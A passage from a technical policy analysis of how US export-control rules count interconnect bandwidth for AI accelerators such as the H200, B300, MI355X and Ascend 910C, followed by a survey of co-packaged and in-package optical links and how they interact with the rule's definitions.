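| Huawei Ascend 910C | 784, plus 100 for network ports | Not itemised | 884 (by die: about 980) | 884 | Yes | No |

For the A800, Nvidia lists 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth but gives no rate for the chip's sixteen-lane PCI Express 4.0 connection. The 64 GB/s in the table is calculated from the lanes, as for the A100.

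The B300, which went on sale in 2025, has eighteen NVLink links that each carry 100 GB/s. AMD's MI355X, from the same year, connects directly to each of the seven other accelerators in its server at 153.6 GB/s. Those links total 1,075 GB/s, just below the 1,100 GB/s threshold, but adding PCI Express puts the chip above it. PCI Express counts in applications to BIS because the 2026 definition includes "a system peripheral bus" among the connections to be counted.

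The table includes Huawei's chip so that a drafter can compare what US firms may sell with what Chinese firms can buy at home. Huawei reports 784 GB/s for the chip's scale-up links. The chip's own network ports, at 400 Gb/s in each direction, add 100 GB/s. If the package also has a sixteen-lane PCI Express 5.0 port for its host, the total is about 1,010 GB/s, still below 1,100.

Which network ports to count depends on where they are. An Nvidia GPU normally reaches the data-centre network through a separate network card, and the data crosses the GPU's PCI Express port on the way, so adding the card's 100 GB/s to the GPU's total would count the same traffic twice. Intel's Gaudi 3 has twenty-four 200 Gb/s Ethernet ports on the chip itself, and all of them count, for a total of 1,200 GB/s, or 1,328 GB/s with PCI Express.

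According to investingLive's summary of the Financial Times' report on the April 2025 letters, the H20 and Intel's Gaudi series "far exceed these requirements". If only links are counted, Gaudi 3 exceeds the limit by about a fifth and the H20 stays under it, so the description fits only the limits that include memory bandwidth.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a House bill, would cover any data-centre chip that reaches one of the thresholds from the April 2025 letters or one of the bill's own computing thresholds. The bill takes its definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090, but this version does not define interconnect bandwidth. If Congress passed this text, the Commerce Department or a court would have to decide whether PCI Express counts, and make the other choices described below. Those choices could affect coverage only for chips below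 the computing thresholds and below 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth. They would not matter for the H20, because its memory bandwidth alone would bring it under the bill.

### Raw and usable rates

Suppliers are inconsistent about encoding overhead. PCI Express figures normally include it. Nvidia's H200 page lists 128 GB/s for PCI Express 5.0, which is the total in both directions for sixteen lanes at the full signalling rate of 32 Gb/s. Encoding uses 2 of every 130 bits, which leaves about 126 GB/s. NVLink figures for the same generation leave the overhead out. Each lane signals at 106.25 Gb/s, but Nvidia's headline figure is based on 100 Gb/s. Nvidia's status tool reports 26.562 GB/s per link and direction on an H100, so eighteen links total 956 GB/s in both directions, compared with the headline 900 GB/s.

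The usual total of 1,028 GB/s for an H200 therefore adds a net figure to a gross one. A consistent count gives 1,026 GB/s net or 1,084 GB/s gross. All three totals are between 600 and 1,100 GB/s, although the gross total is only 16 GB/s below the upper bound.

Applications get even less than the net figure, because each packet also carries a header with its address and type. The size of the loss depends on the size of the transfers. For the MI355X, a 9 per cent deduction would bring the total from 1,203 to below 1,100. If a threshold were based on achieved throughput, some chips would therefore fall above or below it depending on the test program.

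A note in the 2022 rule avoided the problem by using the highest rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The January 2026 rule has no equivalent note. An applicant can reasonably use headline rates, which officials can look up, and say so in the application. The applicant could instead report the gross rate, which leaves some room if the laboratory measures differently. The January rule sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth, so a slightly higher figure does not affect eligibility for case-by-case review.

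### Disabled lanes and shared ports

A manufacturer can turn off a link permanently by blowing fuses on the die. It can also disable the link in firmware, the low-level software that configures the chip, or leave the link's contacts unconnected on the circuit board.

Under the 2022 wording, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, fuses were the safest of these ways to disable links. Firmware was riskier, because the clause did not specify who would have to do the programming. If only the manufacturer holds the cryptographic keys for new firmware, the buyer can't restore the links but the manufacturer can, so on a strict reading the chip is still "programmable to have" the higher rate. When Nvidia launched the A800, it said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. This mattered because an A800 with all twelve links active would have 664 GB/s,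 and an H800 with all eighteen would have 1,028 GB/s.

Leaving links unconnected on the board gave less protection from the controls, because the card would still contain a chip with the faster links. The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled the chips in 3A090 and the computers and assemblies that contain them in a companion entry, 4A090. This made no difference for the H100 plug-in card, whose 728 GB/s was over the threshold anyway.

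The January 2026 definition does not mention programming and counts "all of the IC's inputs and outputs". A fused-off link no longer functions as an input or output. A link that firmware has switched off is harder to classify, because its circuitry is intact and a later update could re-enable it. The cautious approach is to count it, or to exclude it and describe the restriction in the application.

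Some ports share the same wires, so they can't run at the same time. On AMD's recent accelerators, for example, some lanes can work either as Infinity Fabric, AMD's link between accelerators, or as PCI Express. It makes sense to count these lanes once, at their faster rate. If sixteen lanes could run at a combined 153.6 GB/s in one mode and 128 GB/s in the other, they would add 153.6 GB/s to the total, not 281.6 GB/s.

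Separate ports may compete for capacity inside the chip. For example, a chip's external ports may total 1,200 GB/s while its internal network can supply them with only 900 GB/s at a time. Under both definitions, the exporter adds up the rates of the inputs and outputs, so the chip's bandwidth is 1,200 GB/s. The 2022 rule mentioned simultaneous operation only for computing speed, which exporters had to calculate as if "all processing elements are operating simultaneously". For the transfer rate, they used the manufacturer's highest claim, and a manufacturer that advertised 900 GB/s could have defended that number.

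### Two dies in one package

The B300, MI355X and 910C each combine several dies in one package, so the two definitions can differ by thousands of gigabytes per second. The B300's two large dies exchange data at about 10,000 GB/s, roughly five times the total bandwidth of its external ports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "monolithic integrated circuit" as a circuit on a single piece of semiconductor, and a "multichip integrated circuit" as two or more of these "bonded to a common substrate". Each die in a B300 meets the first definition, and the complete package meets the second. The 2022 clause used neither term, only "integrated circuits".

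The connection between the dies therefore counts under the 2022 clause only if each die is a separate circuit. The effect is smaller for the Ascend 910C, whose two dies exchange data at about 540 GB/s. Each die also has half of the package's external ports, or 442 GB/s, so one die would total about 982 GB/s, compared with 884 GB/s for the whole package. Both totals are above the 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s.

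In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package", so the connection between dies doesn't count on any reading. But the phrase implies that a package can hold several ICs, which leaves unclear whether "the IC" is the whole package or a single die. If it is one of the B300's dies, only that die's own external ports count. With the ports split evenly between the dies, the figure would fall from 2,056 to 1,028 GB/s, which is below 1,100.

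That reading is hard to defend. The "other ICs" in the exclusion may be the memory stacks, which the same rule calls "DRAM ICs". Exporters also have to add up TPP across all the dies in a product, and an application that listed the computing speed of two dies but the links of only one would not describe any Nvidia product. Counting bandwidth for the whole package is consistent with how TPP is counted and with how manufacturers publish their figures. It also produces the higher number, so the applicant is less likely to have understated the chip's bandwidth.

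Boards with several packages raise the same question, since exporters may have to add up TPP for a whole board. Suppose a board holds two packages, each with 1,000 GB/s of ports, of which 400 GB/s connect to the other package. The board then has 1,200 GB/s to the outside. Adding the two packages' figures gives 2,000 GB/s, which counts the connection between them twice. The 2026 definition excludes only connections inside a package, so 1,000 GB/s per package follows the text most closely. An applicant whose TPP figure covers the whole board should report both 1,000 GB/s per package and 1,200 GB/s for the board, with an explanation.

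### Memory behind another processor

A processor can use DRAM attached to a different chip. In Nvidia's Grace Hopper module, for example, the GPU has its own HBM, which supplies about 4,000 GB/s in the first version. The GPU can also use the Grace processor's memory, which supplies about 500 GB/s, through the 900 GB/s link between the two chips.

In the January 2026 rule, note 1.a excludes remote DRAM bandwidth from the memory bandwidth figure if the exporter has counted it as interconnect bandwidth, and note 1.b includes all other DRAM bandwidth.

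Grace and Hopper are in separate packages, so the link between them counts as interconnect. Hopper has 900 GB/s of NVLink to other GPUs and 900 GB/s to Grace, for a total of 1,800 GB/s before counting PCI Express. That total already includes the path to Grace's memory, so note 1.a applies and total DRAM bandwidth stays at 4,000 GB/s.

If Nvidia put the same two chips in one package, the link to Grace would no longer count toward the interconnect figure, which would fall to 900. Under Note 1.b, Grace's memory would then count toward the DRAM figure, raising it to about 4,500. The hardware would perform much as before, but the sum of the two figures would fall from 5,800 to 5,400, which matters for any limit on the sum.

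Whether two processors share a package can also affect eligibility for case-by-case review. A processor with 6,000 GB/s of HBM bandwidth and 500 GB/s of remote memory bandwidth would qualify if the second processor were in its own package. If both were in the same package, the total would reach the 6,500 GB/s limit and the processor would not qualify.

Note 1.b doesn't raise the interconnect figure for ordinary GPU servers. In an eight-way H200 server, each GPU can read the HBM of the other seven, which has a combined bandwidth of about 33,600 GB/s. But all of that data arrives over NVLink, and a GPU can't receive it faster than its links allow. The interconnect figure already counts those links at 900 GB/s.

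The notes don't specify whether to count reads alone or mixed reads and writes, which would make a small difference if Grace's memory had to be included in the DRAM figure. A GPU that only reads would get at most 450 GB/s from that memory, the link's capacity in one direction, while mixed reading and writing could use the full 500 GB/s. The higher figure fits the word "aggregate" better.

Counting was simpler in 2022. A link to a host processor counted in full, no matter how much DRAM was behind the processor, because a processor is not a volatile memory. The same was true of links to memory expanders, which attach DRAM to a server through a controller chip on PCI Express.

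### What a laboratory can confirm

The independent laboratory that certifies each shipment under the January 2026 policy must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the transaction beyond its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that used that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name a replacement.

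The requirement to test the chips in the United States has a second purpose, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The chips are made abroad, so they must be imported for testing, which lets the government collect its 25 per cent fee on the sales as an import tariff.

To measure interconnect bandwidth, the laboratory can first read the chip's status registers, which show how many links are active and at what rate. It can then send data in both directions at once and time the transfer. The timing test needs more than one chip, because each link needs a partner of the same speed. A server module has to sit on a board with other modules or switches. Plug-in cards need bridges, which are small connectors that join two cards. Lenovo Press specifies three bridges for each pair of H100 cards. If the laboratory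 fits only one, it will measure about 200 GB/s of the card's 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

The laboratory has to confirm that the chip is "at or below" the figures in the application, which is hard because a speed test can only show that a chip reaches a certain rate. If an application states 400 GB/s and the test measures 380, the result is equally consistent with a chip that has eight working links and one that has eighteen links, ten of them switched off by firmware. Imaging the package can show how many lanes have external contacts, and engineers can try to reactivate the disabled ones, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that reactivation is impossible.

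The laboratory depends on the manufacturer's documents for the rest. Only the design files and fuse records show whether a link is permanently disabled. The laboratory also needs documents to establish which connections stay inside the package, whether a set of lanes has a second, faster mode, and who can sign new firmware. It needs the expertise to judge the manufacturer's claims. The rule gives it no right to demand the manufacturer's files, but the exporter has a reason to cooperate because it is paying for the certificate and cannot ship without it.

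The rule's list of what the laboratory must confirm includes no security test, although the Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing in its press release as a check on "performance and security". The list is not exhaustive, so a laboratory could also examine firmware protections, but it doesn't have to.

Testing every chip would be slow, and the rule's explanatory text allows the laboratory to test a representative sample of a batch. The laboratory must pick the chips, which prevents the exporter from submitting only chips it expects to pass. BIS did not set a sample size. If 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 have faster links than the application states, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time. A sample of about 300 would find at least one with 95 per cent probability.

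Sampling works better for a property shared by the whole product line. If every chip has the same active links, testing a handful is nearly as informative as testing all of them, although uncertainty about disabled links remains. Even a perfect sample only describes the chips on the day of the test. After export, a firmware update could turn links back on across an entire shipment, or the buyer could install the chips on a board that connects more of their ports.

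BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of applicants' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. This is practical while the chips, the exporter and the laboratory are in the United States. IAPS argues that BIS has "almost zero leverage" over how Chinese recipients keep their security commitments after delivery, and anyone trying to inspect link settings in a data centre in China would face the same difficulty.

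## What optical links inside the package change physically

The ports counted so far all send electrical signals out of the accelerator's package over copper. Several companies are developing processors that send light out of the package instead. Fibre carries data much further than copper and can carry more of it per millimetre of chip edge, but the gain depends on where the signal becomes light.

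### Why copper links run short

Inside a processor, data moves along hundreds of parallel wires at a few gigabits per second each. A package has no room for that many outside connections, so a circuit at the edge of the die, the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), merges the data into a few fast lanes. In the newest accelerators, each lane carries 200 Gb/s in one direction.

Copper weakens a signal more at higher frequencies and over longer distances. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, put the loss at about 22 decibels for a 200 Gb/s lane between the processor and a socket at the edge of its circuit board, so less than 1 per cent of the signal's power reaches the socket. The SerDes can compensate by distorting the signal before sending it and cleaning it up on arrival, but this takes power and stops working beyond a certain length. Bernadskiy, Carson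 and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, give passive copper cables a reach of about one metre at this lane rate, and expect tens of centimetres at twice the rate. Their employer, Lightmatter, sells optical links, but Kohli and Teissier also estimate a reach of about a metre.

Copper therefore limits scale-up links to a rack or two. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack with more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres.

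Designers could add lanes instead of speeding them up, but the circuitry for each lane occupies part of the die's edge. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area for computing but only doubles its edge. Memory also takes up edge space, because HBM has to sit right beside the processor. In the GPU that Bernadskiy and colleagues sketch for 2027 or 2028, sixteen HBM stacks line two sides of the package and leave the other two for links.

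Power also limits the number of lanes. Engineers compare links by energy per bit, the energy the circuits at both ends use to move one bit, measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One picojoule per bit at one terabit per second is one watt. A GPU that sends and receives 14.4 Tb/s, twice the NVLink rate of Nvidia's B300, would spend 72 watts on its links at 5 picojoules per bit and 288 watts at 20. The links share a power and cooling budget with the GPU's arithmetic.

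### One bit, three routes to the fibre

Suppose a bit has to travel from a processor in one rack to a processor in another.

With a pluggable module, the SerDes sends the bit as an electrical signal through the package substrate, across the circuit board and into a module at the edge of the box. Inside the module, a signal-processing chip restores and retimes the signal, a driver amplifies it, and a modulator uses the amplified signal to vary the intensity of a laser beam, which enters the fibre. At the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a current, another signal processor recovers the bit, and the bit crosses a second circuit board. Modules called linear pluggable optics leave out the signal processor and rely on the SerDes to do its work.

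Co-packaged optics on a switch shorten the electrical part of the route. The switch maker mounts optical engines, which combine modulators, photodetectors and their electronics, on the same substrate as the switch chip, so a signal travels only millimetres or a centimetre or two on copper before it is converted to light. Nvidia's engines use microring modulators, silicon rings that let one wavelength through or block it as the voltage changes. The lasers stay outside the package in a replaceable module because they fail more often than copper connections and are sensitive to heat. The accelerator at the other end of the link is unchanged, so signals still leave its package on copper and usually reach the fibre through a pluggable module on a network card.

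In-package optical I/O moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals into the accelerator's package. The compute die sends each bit to a neighbouring optical chiplet over a die-to-die link such as UCIe, an industry standard for connecting chiplets. UCIe 2.0 needs about 1.25 picojoules per bit, according to *400-Gbps/λ Ultrafast Silicon Microring Modulator for Scalable Optical Compute Interconnects* (2025). Electronics on the chiplet amplify the signal and feed it to an array of microrings. Each ring can work on a different wavelength, so several signals can share a fibre.

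A photonic interposer is a layer of silicon under the entire processor, with modulators and light channels (waveguides) built into it. It lets the designer spread the SerDes across the whole area of the die above instead of lining them up along its edge. In Lightmatter's Passage, a bit travels less than a tenth of a millimetre before it is converted to light. A waveguide then carries it either to a fibre at the edge or to another die in the same package. Which of the two it goes to matters when an exporter counts the chip's interconnect bandwidth.

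Each route still begins with an electrical step. *2.5D co-packaged optical I/O chipsets on a SiON/Si interposer* (2026) reports that even short traces between a processor and its optical parts lose and distort high-frequency signals. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) reports that the optical modulator and photodetector can also limit a link at 200 Gb/s per lane, so the link still needs signal processing.

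The table gives two estimates of the total energy per bit, in picojoules, including the SerDes.

| Route | Kohli and Teissier | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passive copper cable, up to about 1 m | 5 | About 5 |
| Pluggable module with signal processor | 13.5 | 21 |
| Linear pluggable module | 10 | 13 |
| Co-packaged optics | About 8 | 12 |
| Optical chiplet or photonic interposer | Under 5 (Ayar Labs) | 4.3 (Lightmatter) |

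The two estimates rank the routes in the same order, although their figures for ordinary modules differ by more than half. Both papers argue for a particular technology. Kohli and Teissier favour VCSELs, small lasers that emit light from the surface of a chip, and expect their energy use to be lower than any figure in the table. The last row is the least certain. Its first figure is for a product from Ayar Labs, a Californian maker of optical chiplets, and its second is Lightmatter's projection for its own design. Lightmatter added 2.3 picojoules for its existing optics and lasers to 2 picojoules for a SerDes, and it estimated the SerDes figure by doubling a published one for a different type of SerDes.

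In-package optics match the energy use of a copper cable but work over a far greater distance. Co-packaged optics save less energy when the optical engines sit a centimetre from the chip, because the SerDes still has to drive a lossy connection. Bernadskiy and colleagues find almost no difference between that arrangement and a linear pluggable module.

### How much bandwidth fits along an edge

Edge bandwidth density is the data rate per millimetre of a die's or package's edge. Areal density is the data rate per square millimetre. Engineers usually, but not always, quote both for one direction, so the bit, byte and direction errors described earlier can occur here too.

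The largest die that a manufacturer can print is 33 millimetres on its long side. Bernadskiy and colleagues allow 3 millimetres of edge for a block of eight electrical lanes, so eleven blocks fit along that side. At 200 Gb/s per lane, each block carries 1.6 Tb/s in each direction, or 0.53 Tb/s per millimetre of edge. Together the eleven blocks carry 17.6 Tb/s in each direction. Counting both directions, that is 4,400 GB/s, about two and a half times the B300's 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

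The same calculation for the optical routes uses three further figures from Bernadskiy and colleagues. A co-packaged engine 15 millimetres wide carries 12.8 Tb/s in each direction. A photonic interposer has room for four fibres per millimetre, two for each direction. Each fibre carries 400 Gb/s with eight wavelengths, or about 1,600 Gb/s with sixteen faster ones. The 2025 microring paper gives a UCIe density of 1.79 Tb/s per millimetre for both directions combined, so the table halves it.

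| What sits along the edge | Tb/s per mm, one direction | 33 mm edge, one direction, Tb/s | 33 mm edge, both directions, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical lanes, one row | 0.53 | 17.6 | 4,400 |
| Electrical lanes, partly stacked in depth | 0.80 | 26.4 | 6,600 |
| UCIe 2.0 link to an optical chiplet | 0.90 | 29.5 | 7,400 |
| Co-packaged optical engines | 0.85 | 28.2 | 7,000 |
| Interposer, 8 wavelengths per fibre | 0.80 | 26.4 | 6,600 |
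| Interposer, 16 faster wavelengths per fibre | 3.2 | 105.6 | 26,400 |

Five of the six rows are within a factor of two of each other. Converting to light does not by itself put more data through the edge, because electrical circuits of similar density have to supply the optical parts, and the fibres also take up room. The last row is higher because more wavelengths share each fibre at a higher speed. A design benefits from this only if it can supply enough data to those fibres, so Lightmatter spreads the SerDes across the die. A version of UCIe for finer wiring between chiplets is several times denser than the one in the table and would give an optical chiplet a similar advantage.

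Switches will reach the edge limit before accelerators do. Bernadskiy and colleagues consider a 200 Tb/s switch with 512 ports, whose electrical lanes would need 256 millimetres of edge even if partly stacked. That is more than the combined perimeter of two of the largest dies.

Links with higher areal density take up less space on a board or package. Bernadskiy and colleagues consider a GPU that handles 32 Tb/s in each direction, or 8,000 GB/s in total. With linear pluggable modules, it would need ten, covering more than 20,000 square millimetres of board. Co-packaged engines and the gap beside them would enlarge the GPU's package by about 1,300 square millimetres, or 23 per cent. A photonic interposer would enlarge it by about 200 square millimetres, or 3.5 per cent. These calculations come from Lightmatter, and its own product performs best in the comparison.

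Published areal densities are hard to compare because papers divide bandwidth by different areas. Bernadskiy and colleagues put co-packaged optics at about 34 Gb/s per square millimetre of the whole engine's footprint, or 24 if they include the gap between the engine and the chip. Kohli and Teissier give 500 to 1,000 Gb/s per square millimetre for the same family of microring devices, but count only the area of the optical transmitters and receivers.

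### What had shipped by late 2026

Co-packaged optics reached customers on switches first. In *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) date the first products ready for deployment to 2025 and say pluggable modules are still the default. They work with SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm.

Lambda, a US cloud company, announced that Nvidia switches with co-packaged optics connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra (B300) GPUs at its campus in Quebec, and called this the first large deployment of its kind. According to Nvidia, its first InfiniBand switch of this type has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. These switches are part of the scale-out network. Inside the rack, the GPUs still use NVLink over copper.

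According to figures Broadcom presented in 2024, the optical engines in its 51.2 Tb/s co-packaged switch, Bailly, draw 241 watts and the external lasers 118, or 7 picojoules per bit excluding the SerDes. Kohli and Teissier give about 6.7 for the newer Nvidia and Broadcom engines at 200 Gb/s per lane. They also report a test by Meta and Broadcom in which co-packaged optics ran for more than a million device-hours without a momentary loss of link, although Broadcom was testing its own product. The light in such engines can travel several kilometres through fibre, so distance inside a data centre does not limit these links.

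Optical links inside the package are harder to manufacture. Tu (2026), in *CPO nears mass production*, writes that large-scale use now depends partly on precise alignment, yield and ease of repair. Some companies have therefore turned to near-packaged optics, which place the optical engine on the board beside the package so that a faulty engine doesn't ruin an expensive processor. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground*, reports that SemiAnalysis regards this as an interim step, but that analysts expect volumes to last until the end of the decade.

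These categories are already becoming harder to tell apart. In September 2026, an industry group, the Open CPX MSA Group, published a specification for optical modules that plug into a socket on or next to the package. The modules carry 6.4 or 7.2 Tb/s over lanes of 200 Gb/s, and the same socket accepts copper cables. A manufacturer could therefore sell one package design with either optical or electrical links.

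Optics inside the accelerator's package were at an earlier stage. Ayar Labs (2026) announced on 3 December that it and the chip designer MediaTek had sent finished designs for a set of optical engines to be manufactured. Some versions carry 200 Gb/s per wavelength. Customers had not yet received the first chips for evaluation.

Lightmatter (2026) showed co-packaged optics in a switch tray and an accelerator tray at an industry summit in October. The switch combined eight 25.6 Tb/s optical engines, for just over 200 Tb/s in a chassis one rack unit (about 4.4 centimetres) high, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter攜台廠OCP秀200Tbps交換器 CPO拚2029年大出貨* (2026). Nick Harris, Lightmatter's chief executive, told Taiwanese journalists that the company would ship near-packaged optics in 2027 and co-packaged optics in large volumes from late 2028 into 2029. He said the photonic interposer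 would come after 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter 揭 CPO 放量時程 日月光、創意參與矽光子布局*. The highest density in the table above is for the interposer design, so it describes a chip that nobody could buy in 2026.

The chip company Marvell completed its purchase of Celestial AI, another start-up in this field, on 2 February (Marvell, 2026). Celestial's Photonic Fabric technology puts optical chiplets inside the accelerator's package. Marvell's *Photonic Fabric™ Technology* claims a reach of many metres, enough to join several racks, and about 75 per cent less power than traditional networks. A reduction from 21 to about 5 picojoules per bit would produce that saving, so the claim is plausible in comparison with ordinary pluggable modules. Compared with a one-metre copper cable, the saving would probably be close to zero.

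Radha Nagarajan, a senior vice-president at Marvell, said in September that near-packaged optics would probably come to market first, in 2027 or 2028, and that Marvell was still exploring optics on the accelerator side (聯合新聞網, *AI 下一戰轉向光互連 邁威爾：NPO 2027至2028年進市場*).

By late 2026, none of these companies had announced volume shipments of an accelerator with optics in its own package. Accelerators with optical scale-up links were already in wide use, but their optics were outside the package. Google has linked its TPUs this way since the fourth generation. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes cubes of 64 chips, four along each side, in which every chip connects to six neighbours. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 links that leave it by fibre, 96 in all. The fibres run to optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect the light, so operators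 can join cubes in different arrangements and route around faulty ones. Only a quarter of the link ends in a cube are optical, and the rest connect nearby chips.

### CloudMatrix 384: a large system without optics in the package

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optics for a much larger share of its traffic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, describes how the system connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 general-purpose processors through a network called Unified Bus. Any accelerator can exchange data with any other at nearly full speed.

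The system fills sixteen racks. Twelve of them hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight accelerators, four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips. The other four hold a second tier of switches, in seven independent groups of 16 chips with 48 ports per chip. Each of a server's seven switch chips connects to a different group, with one link to every chip in that group.

In each group, 48 servers with 16 links each need 768 ports, exactly the number that 16 switch chips with 48 ports each provide. Each server's links to the second tier have the same total capacity as its links to its own accelerators, so the design creates no bottleneck between servers.

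A bit travelling between servers first goes over copper from the accelerator to a switch chip in the same server. A pluggable module then sends it over fibre to the second tier of switches. It returns over another fibre to a switch chip in the destination server, then goes over copper to the accelerator there. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that the system needs 6,912 linear pluggable modules of 400 Gb/s, or eighteen per accelerator, the vast majority for scale-up.

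Huawei's engineers have published different figures for how much this detour slows communication. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, and that the delay grows by less than a microsecond. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which has several Huawei co-authors, reports 170 GB/s in one direction within a server and 150 GB/s between servers, a drop of 12 per cent. The delay rose from 0.7 to 2.1 microseconds. The two papers may have tested different operations, but the later paper's figures are safer to use because it gives the measurements. Light crosses 20 metres of fibre in about a tenth of a microsecond, so most of the extra delay must come from the additional switches and their electronics.

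The system draws about 560 kilowatts, according to heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Patel and colleagues put that at 4.1 times the power of a GB200 NVL72, for 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic against the NVL72's 180. The optical links explain little of the difference. At the 10 to 13 picojoules per bit in the energy table, 6,912 modules of 400 Gb/s would use 28 to 36 kilowatts including their SerDes, about 5 or 6 per cent of the total. The accelerators probably account for more of the difference, because each one is slower than Nvidia's and Huawei needs more than five times as many.

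Patel and colleagues write that in 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system, which linked 256 H100 GPUs optically. Nvidia never put it into production because the transceivers and the second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. In 2024, Nvidia said that using pluggable optics for the links of its 72-GPU rack would have taken 20 kilowatts, a sixth of the rack's power budget.

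Counting both directions, each GPU in an NVL72 has 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and the 72 GPUs together have about 130,000 GB/s. Each accelerator in a CloudMatrix has only 784 GB/s of scale-up bandwidth, but the 384 accelerators together have about 301,000 GB/s. Huawei reached this larger total without putting optics in the accelerators' packages.

### Which quantities change

Reach changes most, from about a metre on copper to hundreds of metres or more on fibre. Pluggable modules already provide that reach, but moving the optics into the package reduces the energy and board space needed. For Lightmatter's hypothetical GPU with 32 Tb/s in each direction, the links would draw about 416 watts with linear pluggable modules and 138 watts with Lightmatter's interposer.

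The number of accelerators connected at high speed can also rise, until the switches run out of ports. With one layer of switches, every accelerator needs a port on every switch, so a switch with 512 ports can serve at most 512 accelerators. Huawei reached 384 accelerators by adding a second layer of switches, which increased the delay. Connecting 512 of Lightmatter's hypothetical GPUs through one layer would take 80 switches with 512 ports each and, at 400 Gb/s per fibre, about 82,000 fibres. Harris told journalists that lasers and fibre are in short supply, and that optical scale-up networks may need 10 to 100 times as much fibre as scale-out networks.

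Optical links raise a chip's bandwidth only if the designer builds more bandwidth into the processor. If a compute die supplies an optical chiplet with 7.2 Tb/s, the chiplet sends 7.2 Tb/s, the same as copper would have carried. Optics make higher bandwidth possible by saving energy and, in designs with many wavelengths per fibre, space at the chip's edge. A designer can use these savings to add links, or use the saved power for arithmetic and leave the links as they are.

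Optical links do not change the processor's computing speed, its TPP, or the bandwidth of its HBM. In Lightmatter's example, the HBM supplies about 26,000 GB/s, more than three times the GPU's total link bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

Delay stays at about 5 nanoseconds per metre, because light in glass travels at roughly the same speed as a signal in a copper cable. Across 30 metres, that adds about 150 nanoseconds each way, comparable to the 100 to 250 nanoseconds that Bernadskiy and colleagues give for an entire scale-up connection. Software that waits for many small messages therefore runs more slowly across a row of racks than within one rack, however much bandwidth the fibres provide.

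## Applying the definitions to chips with optics in the package

The January 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth, like the 2022 clause, counts optical and electrical ports the same way. When the optics are inside the package, it is difficult to decide which ports belong to the chip, because a separate piece of silicon now carries links that used to leave the processor directly.

The following examples use hypothetical chips with round numbers. The wording proposed for each case is new and does not come from any rule or bill.

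### What "the IC" refers to

BIS uses "integrated circuit" (IC) for both a single die and a finished package. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) describes a chiplet as "a tiny integrated circuit". An optical chiplet also fits that description, because the control list's examples of integrated circuits include optical ones. The 2026 exclusion of "other ICs on the same package" likewise uses "ICs" to mean individual dies.

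Other provisions treat the package as the IC. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "microprocessor microcircuit" to include multichip circuits and sets of chips designed to work together. Its January 2025 rule has factories estimate the transistors in the "final packaged IC", as distinct from the die. A note on HBM in the same rule uses "integrated circuit" in both senses in one sentence, describing a co-packaged integrated circuit that contains a logic integrated circuit.

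For interconnect bandwidth, the better reading is that the definition applies to the package, as it was for the two dies of a B300. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked applicants for "copackaged DRAM capacity", which only a package has. In addition, a laboratory can connect its equipment only to the outside of a finished package. This reading would make the same-package exclusion unnecessary, because a link inside the package is not one of the package's inputs or outputs. That is a fair objection, but BIS may have added the exclusion to remove doubt.

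The unit treated as "the IC" should not extend much beyond the package. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) separates 3A090 chips from the 4A090 products that contain them, so a server or tray is not itself "the IC". The treatment of boards is less certain, because CSET reads the rules as adding up the TPP of several packages on one board.

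The examples call these two approaches the package reading and the die reading.

### An accelerator beside an optical chiplet

Suppose a compute die exchanges 4,000 GB/s with an optical chiplet beside it, counting both directions. The chiplet passes all of this data to and from fibres. The compute die also has its own 128 GB/s PCI Express port.

Under the 2022 wording the total is 4,128 GB/s on either reading. The package reading counts the fibres and the die reading counts the link to the chiplet, because the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded only volatile memories. The 2026 wording gives different totals:

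| Where the signal becomes light | Package reading, GB/s | Die reading, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Pluggable module at the edge of the box | 4,128 | 4,128 |
| Optical engine on the board beside the package | 4,128 | 4,128 |
| Optical chiplet inside the package | 4,128 | 128 |

If the definition applies to the die, the link to the chiplet does not count, because it connects to another IC on the same package. The fibre bandwidth is then attributed to the chiplet rather than the compute die. Moving the optics a few centimetres into the package would therefore remove 97 per cent of the reported figure without changing what the accelerator can do.

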